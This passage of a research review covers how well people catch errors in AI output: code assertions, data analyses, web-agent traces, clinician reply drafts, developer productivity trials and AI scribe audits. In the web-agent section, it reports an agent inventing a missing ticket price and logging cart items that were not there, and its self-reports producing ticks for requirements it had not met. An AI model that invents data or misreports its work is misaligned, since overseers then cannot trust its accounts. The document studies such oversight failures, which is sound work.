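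A second experiment measured checking time without repair time. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers only to judge whether assertions were correct. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. The programmers took 123 seconds on average when they recognised a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, they took about as long when they judged them rightly (103 seconds) as when they judged them wrongly (108 seconds).

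So finding an error does seem to take longer, even when nobody has to fix it. It is still unclear whether people find errors because they spend longer checking, or spend longer because they already suspect an error. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. Those who rejected an assertion had often become suspicious first and then looked for an example to confirm it, so in those cases the suspicion lengthened the check. To find out whether extra time helps people find more errors, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of time.

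### Judging the tests themselves

Developers increasingly use language models to write the tests as well as the code. Some researchers hope that a person could then review a few short assertions instead of the whole program. This would help only if people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

The programmers in this experiment accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the faulty ones. In the terms used earlier, the hit rate was 49% and the false alarm rate 26%, which gives a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.33. The programmers could partly distinguish faulty assertions from correct ones, and they leaned towards acceptance. Their confidence was about four out of five whether they were right or wrong.

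Results again varied widely between functions. For one function, which finds the items that two lists have in common, 92% of programmers accepted the correct assertion but only 10% rejected the faulty one. For another, programmers rejected 82% of the faulty assertions but also most of the correct ones.

In this study, a faulty assertion was one that raises an error on a correct result, which is a nuisance but gives the developer something to investigate. An incomplete assertion lets wrong results through, so a passed test can be misleading. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a function that should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance. A model wrote an assertion that checks the answer only when it is "true", so a function that always returned "false" would pass every time.

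The programmers also rated how completely each assertion covered the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with a separate measure of how many bugs each assertion could catch. The two were positively correlated, which they take as a sign that developers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones. But the correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the ratings would be a poor guide to what a passing test leaves unchecked.

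Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Programmers did not do significantly better with accurate comments than with none, and they did worse with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with accurate ones. They were also more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 out of five compared with 3.99), so leaving something out of an explanation may make it more reassuring.

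Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experienced programmers judged assertions better, whereas experience did help in Dissanayake's experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, since reading a line of dense logic is a narrower skill than building and testing a function. The difference may also be due to chance, because Dissanayake's lowest and highest skill groups had only 13 people combined.

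### Data analysis by people who don't program

Many people who ask an AI system to analyse a spreadsheet can't read the code it writes. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-English accounts of eight analyses by Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A note in each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes. The three participants who were best at finding shortcomings earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

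Even so, participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. Virk and Liu observed that participants pointed out explicit flaws, such as faulty logic, more often than missing elements. When the AI had to add new variables that might help predict sales, nobody named the ones it should have included. Most participants also failed to notice that an analysis of sales spikes ignored holidays, although marketers know well that holidays affect sales.

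This is one of the few direct observations of people missing omissions more often than inaccuracies, but Virk and Liu report it as an impression from participants' comments and give no counts for the two kinds of flaw. They also didn't match the flaws for difficulty, and they expanded their list to include flaws that only participants had noticed.

One gap was easier to find. The task was to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey with 18 new people, eight of nine noticed when the researchers divided the account of the AI's work into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods, which some participants found too technical.

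The request named the price range, so participants could find this gap by comparing the request with the answer. The billing defect was similar, because the task brief mentioned refunds. The question about sales peaks, however, did not mention holidays. None of these experiments tested it directly, but people may catch omissions reasonably well when someone has written down what the work must contain, and poorly when they have to think of it themselves.

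People with more data experience also struggle when they see only the conclusion. In the second experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people with jobs related to data analysis rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop. Four were wrong. In two, the AI had supposedly misreported a number, for example by turning 1,844 into "over 2,000". In the other two, the analysis lacked a filter, so a figure for customers of all ages was presented as the figure for those aged 45 to 70.

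| Average accuracy rating (−3 to +3) | Statement only | With the code | With the steps and errors marked in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Participants who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Those who also saw the code became more doubtful of the wrong statements, but on average they ended up undecided.

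Because the red marks covered every error and nothing else, the impressive results in the last column show how people respond to a perfect checker, which no real system provides. Law and colleagues also averaged the ratings for all four wrong statements, so readers can't tell whether participants found the missing filters harder to notice than the misreported numbers.

### Following an agent's steps

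Some agents keep a record of their work, called a trace, which a reviewer can inspect afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors using traces. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser. Its trace showed the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

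In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and could step in whenever they wanted. The finished results were often wrong:

- One of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong. The log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.
- Five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site failed, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled through the appetiser section.
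- Ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes gave the wrong amount.

The most common fault in the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where the aquarium is. Only two participants realised this, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment.

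Participants didn't always correct an incomplete recipe list when they noticed the omission. One saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". A researcher who counted only the corrected lists would record this as a failure to notice the omission.

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 39% of the wrong results correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain these differences. When participants accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible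 plan and still misread a page, and the flowchart showed the plan more clearly than the pages.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the results were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

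| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All results judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants recognised the same number of wrong results as before, and the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. They found errors about 40 seconds faster, but with so few cases, there may not have been any real gain in speed. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident than before.

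The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. Like a passed test, a tick could be mistaken for an independent check. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, which probably helped them with both interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use.

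Participants in both of the later studies wanted to know which sources the agent had skipped and what it had looked for without success. One said they couldn't tell whether the agent's search was complete: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that future traces include dead ends and alternative paths. That would help with the youth ticket, because the agent had looked for the price and could report that it hadn't found one. It would help less with the tuna recipes, which were in a part of the page that the agent had never looked at.

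## Measurements of the time that checking takes

Several participants who judged the web agent's results said that they wouldn't redo a task to check it in everyday use. Their reluctance makes sense, because someone who repeats a whole task hasn't saved any time by delegating it. AI help saves time only if

prompting + checking + (chance of repair × repair time) < doing the task by hand

Suppose a report takes 30 minutes to write by hand. Prompting the AI takes 3 minutes, and 40% of its drafts need a 20-minute repair, which averages 8 minutes per draft. The AI therefore saves time only if checking takes less than 19 minutes. If checking takes 12 minutes, the total is 23 minutes and the AI saves 7, but if checking takes 20 minutes, the total is 31 and writing by hand is quicker.

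People repair only the errors they find, however, so poor checking makes AI look more efficient. Suppose the 12-minute check catches only half of the drafts that need a repair. Repairs then average 4 minutes instead of 8, and the total falls to 19 minutes, but one report in five goes out with an error. Skipping the check would cut the total to 3 minutes per report. A shorter time is an improvement only if the finished work is sound, and few of the studies that timed people at work also counted the errors they left in it.

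The formula also covers only one person's time. If the writer skips the check and a manager who doesn't know the material spends 15 minutes on it, the writer's total falls to 11 minutes, but together they spend 26. The writer would report a saving of 19 minutes, although the organisation has saved only 4.

Time spent checking, total time on the task and time moved to another person are separate, and readers may learn little about the others from a study that measures one of them. Checking time is the hardest to isolate. For example, Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but the 10.8 minutes included the repairs.

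### Replies to patients

Replies to patients are easier to time than most work, because the hospital's record system logs when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used these logs to study 122 primary care physicians in San Diego. Fifty-two had volunteered to receive AI drafts. The researchers randomly chose 25 of them to get the drafts at once and 27 three weeks later. The other 70 physicians got none.

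Two more studies used less controlled comparisons. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared times before and during a pilot at Stanford. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital, who could start each reply from the AI draft or a blank page.

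| Study and comparison | Before starting the reply | Writing the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues: access to drafts or no access | 21.8% longer with access | 5.9% shorter with access, not significant | No figure |
| Garcia and colleagues: during the pilot or before it | No change | No change | No change |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues: at least 10% of the draft kept or a blank page | 53 or 34 seconds | 74 or 88 seconds | 153 or 157 seconds, not significant |

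The Dutch figures are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

In San Diego, volunteers with drafts spent about 6 seconds longer reading a typical message and apparently saved about 4 seconds of writing. This is the best evidence that drafts lengthen reading, because the volunteers who got drafts first were chosen at random. But something besides the drafts may have slowed the volunteers down, since the delayed group's median reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds in the three weeks before its members had any drafts, while the median for physicians outside the pilot rose only from 21 to 22.

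The reading time in the San Diego study included both the patient's message and the draft, and physicians could keep checking after they started the reply. The study therefore suggests that drafts gave physicians more to read before they replied, but it doesn't show that checking slowed their work overall.

The Dutch clinicians similarly spent less time writing and more time reading, but they chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for different kinds of messages. They also saw the draft before they chose a blank page, so the 34 seconds may include a glance at a draft they rejected. Replies that kept at least 10% of the draft were about 60% longer than replies from a blank page (54 words compared with 34). Clinicians therefore produced more text in the same time, although patients may not want longer answers.

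The comparison in the table leaves out 302 replies that clinicians started from the draft but rewrote almost completely. These were more than half of all replies started from a draft, and their median total time was 171 seconds, 14 seconds more than for replies written from a blank page. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues note that some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by mistake. Others may have tried to use it and given up, in which case having a draft wasted some of their time.

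### A 7% saving at NYU

A larger study at New York University did find that clinicians replied to patients faster when they started from an AI draft. The study followed more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, an announcement by the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon. The median response time was 331 seconds when clinicians started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a difference of about 7%.

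Clinicians started from a draft only 19.4% of the time when they saw one, and they preferred short, readable and informative drafts. The messages they answered from drafts may have been quicker to answer anyway, so the drafts may not have caused the whole difference in time.

Reviewing a draft takes time even if the draft goes unused. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. By that estimate, a message that takes 20 seconds to read would take 47 seconds with its draft.

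Time spent looking at unused drafts could easily cancel the saving. In 100 cases, clinicians would use about 19 drafts and save 24 seconds on each, or roughly 460 seconds in all. If they spent just 6 seconds looking at each of the other 81 drafts, they would lose about 490 seconds. This rough calculation treats medians as averages, but it supports the researchers' suggestion that hospitals generate drafts only for messages where clinicians are likely to use them.

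The saving may also depend on who writes the reply. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff, in which using a draft saved an average of 13 seconds per message. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians saved 3. The NYU researchers also observed that drafts allowed support staff to handle more of the messages. Drafts therefore free doctors' time partly by moving work to support staff, who may be less likely to notice when a reply lacks a drug warning.

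Clinicians often feel that drafts lighten their work even when logged times don't fall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that measured savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians perceived less burden. In Garcia's pilot, scores for task load and work exhaustion improved while the times stayed the same. The clinicians may be right, since editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. But neither a feeling of relief nor a self-reported time is a measurement of time, and some of the studies covered in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used self-reported times.

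### Predicted edits and actual editing time

A Dartmouth analysis drew on far more messages but did not time anyone. Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), cites 146,000 conversations and warns that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), used 144,000 of the conversations to train models and drew its test messages from only the remaining 2,000.

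The researchers predicted the amount of editing by comparing each AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message. A language model looked for each of the clinician's sentences in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as additions the clinician would have to make, and unmatched material in the draft counted as deletions.

Suppose a doctor's own reply would have five sentences, the draft has ten, and two of them match. She would have to add three sentences and delete eight. The score is F1, the same kind of combined measure that Fu and colleagues used for missing lines:

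2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions) = 4 ÷ 15 = 0.27

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret such a score as a 27% reduction in editing. The paper's estimate of 25–26% comes from its best models' scores of 0.25 and 0.26. But a doctor who would write five sentences from scratch must instead read the draft's ten sentences, delete eight and write three. This could be faster or slower than writing the reply herself, depending on how long each step takes, which the score doesn't measure.

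The method also counts every difference of opinion as an edit. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, about the same as the best models. In practice, clinicians accept a lot of wording they wouldn't have chosen. At the Dutch hospital, the typical reply that kept at least 10% of the draft had an 86% word overlap with it. Many of the physicians in Biro's experiment sent faulty drafts unchanged. Predicted edits may therefore be a poor guide to how much time clinicians will spend, especially if they check less than they should.

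Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the paper, guesses that a draft would substantially benefit physicians only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. Dartmouth leaves measuring actual editing time to future work. Ratings of effort don't measure that time either. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that, for 51 messages, replies from the hospital's own models would need less editing than replies from the record system's built-in tool.

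### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known evidence that AI can slow people down comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI.

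Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

These figures are for total task time. Developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including any changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code, but the colleague's time wasn't counted.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Developers were slower with AI, but this breakdown doesn't establish that reviewing caused the slowdown, or how much of it, because some of the reviewing replaced writing. To test that, the researchers would have had to vary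 how much developers checked, but they varied only whether developers could use AI. They considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five of them contributed.

Earlier experiments had found large time savings, and the time that checking takes may be one reason their results differ from those of METR's trial. The largest speedup that Becker and colleagues cite, 56%, came from an experiment in which developers wrote a very basic web server that had to pass a set of automatic tests, which did much of the checking for them. Developers in METR's trial had to satisfy the standards of mature projects, where both checking and repair may take far longer. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

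In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Trial and group | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

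Both intervals in the second trial include no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

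These gaps probably hide some of AI's benefit, since the missing tasks and developers were the ones people expected AI to help most. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20% speedup under deliberately generous assumptions about what was missing, though its author doesn't offer this as a best guess.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The estimate for the original developers went from a slowdown to an uncertain speedup, so *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, is mistaken when it describes their result as essentially unchanged.

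The 19% slowdown is still a valid result for experienced developers using early-2025 tools on code they knew well, but it is not an estimate for today's tools. The developers mistakenly believed they had been faster, which is still a good reason to measure time instead of asking people about it.

Tasks were harder to time in the second trial because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Developers lose little time to waiting if they can do other work meanwhile. Checking still needs their attention, so it may become a larger share of the time they spend on a task as agents work for longer on their own.

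### Reviews that fall to colleagues

Software developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the program. If AI lets developers submit more pull requests, their colleagues have more to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, dating from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company approached the goal in the tenth month, and by then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

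The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review.

If a team's output doubled from 100 pull requests a month to 200 while its review rate fell by the same amount, from 89% to 68%, people would review 136 pull requests instead of 89, or about 50% more. But 64 would be merged without human review, compared with 11 before. Reviewers would be doing more work, yet far more code would go unread by anyone except possibly its author.

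AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. This is elapsed time, which can include nights, weekends and hours the author spent fixing something, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer checking. He et al. treat the difference as a correlation, and the kinds of change in the two groups may have differed.

The study is good evidence that review work increased for colleagues and partly moved to machines. It doesn't establish how many hours moved, because He and colleagues counted pull requests per reviewer and didn't time the reviews. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience with it, so the study doesn't show that the company's work became slower.

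The lighter review led to no visible increase in faulty code, since the rates at which the company reversed changes or fixed them after merging stayed flat. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or the automated reviewers may have been doing a good job. There may also have been errors that nobody had found yet, because these rates include only faults that someone has noticed.

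In open-source projects, a fast merge may mean that nobody checked the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI had no explicit review, and that projects closed them faster than those written by people alone or by AI alone. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved especially quickly, while their work without AI took longer.

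*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in projects connected with AI development. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore explain the gap. AI use also often leaves no trace, so some of the code with no trace of it probably came from AI.

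*Vibe Coding* also cites figures from Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than individual productivity by May 2026. Whether the extra review time cancels out the productivity gain depends on how many hours developers already spent writing and reviewing. If a developer spends 20 hours a week writing code and 2 hours reviewing it, a 10% saving on writing frees 2 hours, so review time would have to double to cancel out the saving. If the developer already spends 10 hours reviewing, a 20% increase is enough.

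### The time needed to find what is missing

None of these studies timed the search for omissions separately from other checking. The break-even formula suggests that it could be the most time-consuming part. Suppose that writing the report by hand takes 30 minutes, including 15 to read the source material. Suppose also that checking the statements in an AI draft takes 8 minutes, because the reviewer can go straight to the relevant passages. Adding 3 minutes for prompting and an average of 8 for repairs brings the total to 19 minutes, which saves 11.

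The reviewer may have to read the whole source to find out what the draft omits. That adds 15 minutes and brings the total to 34. Having read the source, the reviewer might check the statements faster, perhaps in 3 minutes instead of 8. The total would then be 29 minutes, one minute less than writing the report by hand, and the reviewer would still have to add whatever was missing.

The time saved depends on how much of the original task the check repeats. A lawyer who has to redo the research to be sure that a draft omits no binding precedent saves only the writing time. A reviewer saves much more if they already know the source, or if they have a reliable list of what the work must contain, provided that making the list doesn't take as long as reading the source.

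A doctor replying to a patient has to read the patient's message with or without AI. She might also have to open the patient's medication list and think about what the reply should mention. In the Dutch figures, clinicians who used a draft took 19 seconds longer to start their reply than those who chose a blank page. The typical draft they used had 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That leaves about 6 seconds for these further steps, compared with 44 seconds for an average verification in the InkSync experiment.

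Some of the clinicians may have already known the patient's history, or kept checking while they edited. The logs can't show whether a doctor was considering drug interactions or correcting the tone, or whether the draft omitted anything.

Seegmiller's comparison gives some idea of how much clinicians may need to add to AI drafts. The drafts from the best commercial model contained about 43% of the content of clinicians' own replies. Much of the rest may not have been necessary, since one clinician's reply contained only about 25% of the content of another's reply to the same message. But questions about symptoms were a large and consistent gap, appearing in 36% of clinicians' replies and only 2% of drafts from small models without special instructions or training.

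Adding a question takes a few seconds once the doctor has thought of it. If she doesn't think of it, she sends the reply sooner, which will look like time saved in a study that measures only time. To avoid this, researchers could plant omissions and inaccuracies in drafts and give the same drafts to two groups of reviewers. One group would check only what the drafts state, while the other would also look for missing information. The researchers would record the time spent on checking and on repair separately.

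## Audits and incidents from systems in use

Researchers planted or selected the errors in most of the experiments described so far. Audits instead examine the errors that AI systems make in ordinary use, or in something close to it. An audit can count the errors in AI drafts or the errors that remain after a person has approved them. Most audits count only the errors in drafts, so they don't measure how many of those errors reviewers catch.

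Many audits concern AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Some of their errors are absurd. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of one scribe in a cardiology clinic, reports that the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". Other errors are much harder to spot. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found one note that gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol and another that recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. A hospital that relied on the second note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

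### How many drafts contain errors

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger audits of notes about real patients. In 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts.

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Rated a serious risk if uncorrected |
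|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |

The survey counted something said during the visit as an accidental inclusion if the note got it wrong, attributed it to the wrong person or shouldn't have contained it. Most accidental inclusions, and the hallucinations, are inaccuracies by the definitions used here. Omissions were the most common error only because the survey counted these two groups separately. Together, the two groups total 74 errors, compared with 64 omissions, and include twice as many serious errors as the omissions do.

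These figures themselves come from human review. The physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and Taylor and colleagues did not compare the drafts with recordings. The figures therefore exclude any detail that the draft left out and the physician had forgotten.

Ten physicians who tested a tool for summarising patients' records complained about missing information 46 times and about hallucinations or other false statements five times. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed the physicians' comments on 147 summaries in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. One false statement described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note called it severe.

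Kahl and colleagues write that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they had no independent count of either, so they couldn't test this. The physicians may have mentioned few hallucinations because there were few, or because they didn't notice them. The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could process only a few notes at a time, so some omissions probably came from a limit that newer models don't have.

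### The census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues counted errors without relying on physicians' memories. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes, and then used language models to look for errors:

1. One model went through every note 12 times, 11 of them in search of a particular kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated their importance, which left 5,898.
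3. Two models from different developers tried to refute each remaining candidate, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 candidates survived.

Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one of the surviving errors. The scribes had no access to patient records, and having it might have prevented some mistakes. If invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

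The researchers tested real products, but the consultations used actors or written scenarios, including 40 that the researchers wrote. They work at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, so the commercial interest mentioned earlier applies here too. They published their prompts, code and findings, so others can repeat the count on other products.

The result depends heavily on how strictly the checking models screened candidate errors. In step 3, the researchers told the models to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. When they repeated this step on 115 of the notes, they told one of the models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Fox and colleagues don't claim either figure is the true rate.

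A physician on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 candidate errors that survived the models' review, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. The clinicians may have been right, or they may tend to agree when someone shows them a supposed error. The test did not include items known to be correct, which could have shown which explanation was right.

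### Why the share of omissions varies so much

Omissions made up 23% of the errors in the census. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven scribes on eight acted consultations and found that 84% of errors were omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Kernberg and colleagues in which omissions made up 86% of the errors in notes by ChatGPT-4. The share was much lower in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), where a scribe recorded simulated medication histories from video and 10 of its 46 errors (22%) were omissions.

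| Audit | What counted as an omission | Who judged | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menz and colleagues | A missing entry in a medication history | Researchers, against a human-written record | 22% |
| Fox and colleagues | A missing fact that the checking models couldn't excuse | Language models | 23% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Anything the physician would have included | The physician who saw the patient | 45% |
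| Draper and colleagues | Any clinical detail discussed but not recorded | Researchers, against a transcript | 84% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | A missing item from a list of key content | Two clinical experts | 86% |

The figure for Taylor's study is calculated from its counts and includes four reports of bias in the total.

Much of the variation comes from what the note had to contain. Draper's team could count any clinical detail that came up in the consultation. Since a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation, this rule will produce many omissions, some of them trivial. A medication history has a fixed set of entries, such as the drug's name and strength, which leaves less room to dispute what is missing. The census also did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere else in the note. In a sample of 40 omissions that the checking models had rejected, ten were rejected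 for this reason.

The mix of errors found also depends on the judge. The models in the census upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A model can check whether a statement is invented by searching the transcript, but it can nearly always find some argument that a missing detail wasn't needed. Fox and colleagues calculate that if the models had upheld omissions as often as inventions, omissions would have been the largest category.

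Some studies also count hallucinations and omissions against different totals. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe as affiliated with a vendor, 1.47% of the sentences in notes contained a hallucination and 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts contained information that the note omitted. The second rate is a little over twice the first, but the difference in counts can be much larger because a transcript can be longer than its note. If a typical note had 30 sentences and its transcript 120, the average consultation would produce about 0.4 hallucinations and 4.1 omissions, or more than nine omissions per hallucination.

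Two audits can agree more closely than their headline figures suggest when both give rates out of the same total. Physicians in Taylor's audit reported omissions in 18% of notes, and the census found them in 15.4%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the methods had little else in common.

The share of errors that are omissions also varies by product. In Biro and colleagues' earlier study of two scribes, the same reviewers classed 83% of one product's errors as omissions and 54% of the other's. Menz's scribe had video of the medicine packets, which probably helps explain its low share of omissions.

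Four doctors rated the severity of each error in Draper's study. They considered 5.3% of the omissions serious, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the other inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all serious errors. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably start with the hallucinations and other inaccuracies, since each is more likely to be serious than an omission, but would miss most of the serious errors by stopping there.

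### What review removes

The most detailed record of errors before and after review predates AI scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) covers 217 notes that physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned the speech into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician signed the note. The researchers compared each version with the original recording.

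| | Software's version | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Errors in which words were missing | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |
| Errors in which words were added | 2,200 | 99 | 81 |

The improvement cited at the start as an effect of human review comes from the first row. Most of it came from transcriptionists, whose job is to correct such text. Few clinics that use AI scribes have anyone in that role. The physicians then cut the number of notes with a significant error by about half.

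The table also allows a rough comparison of omissions and inaccuracies. By the time the notes were signed, errors with missing words had fallen by 95% and errors with added words by 96%, so reviewers seem to have dealt with both about equally well. However, a missing word often leaves a broken sentence, which makes it easier to notice than a missing fact. In one error that survived all three stages, the sentence still made sense without the missing words. A physician had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "as needed" for pain, and the signed note left out "as needed".

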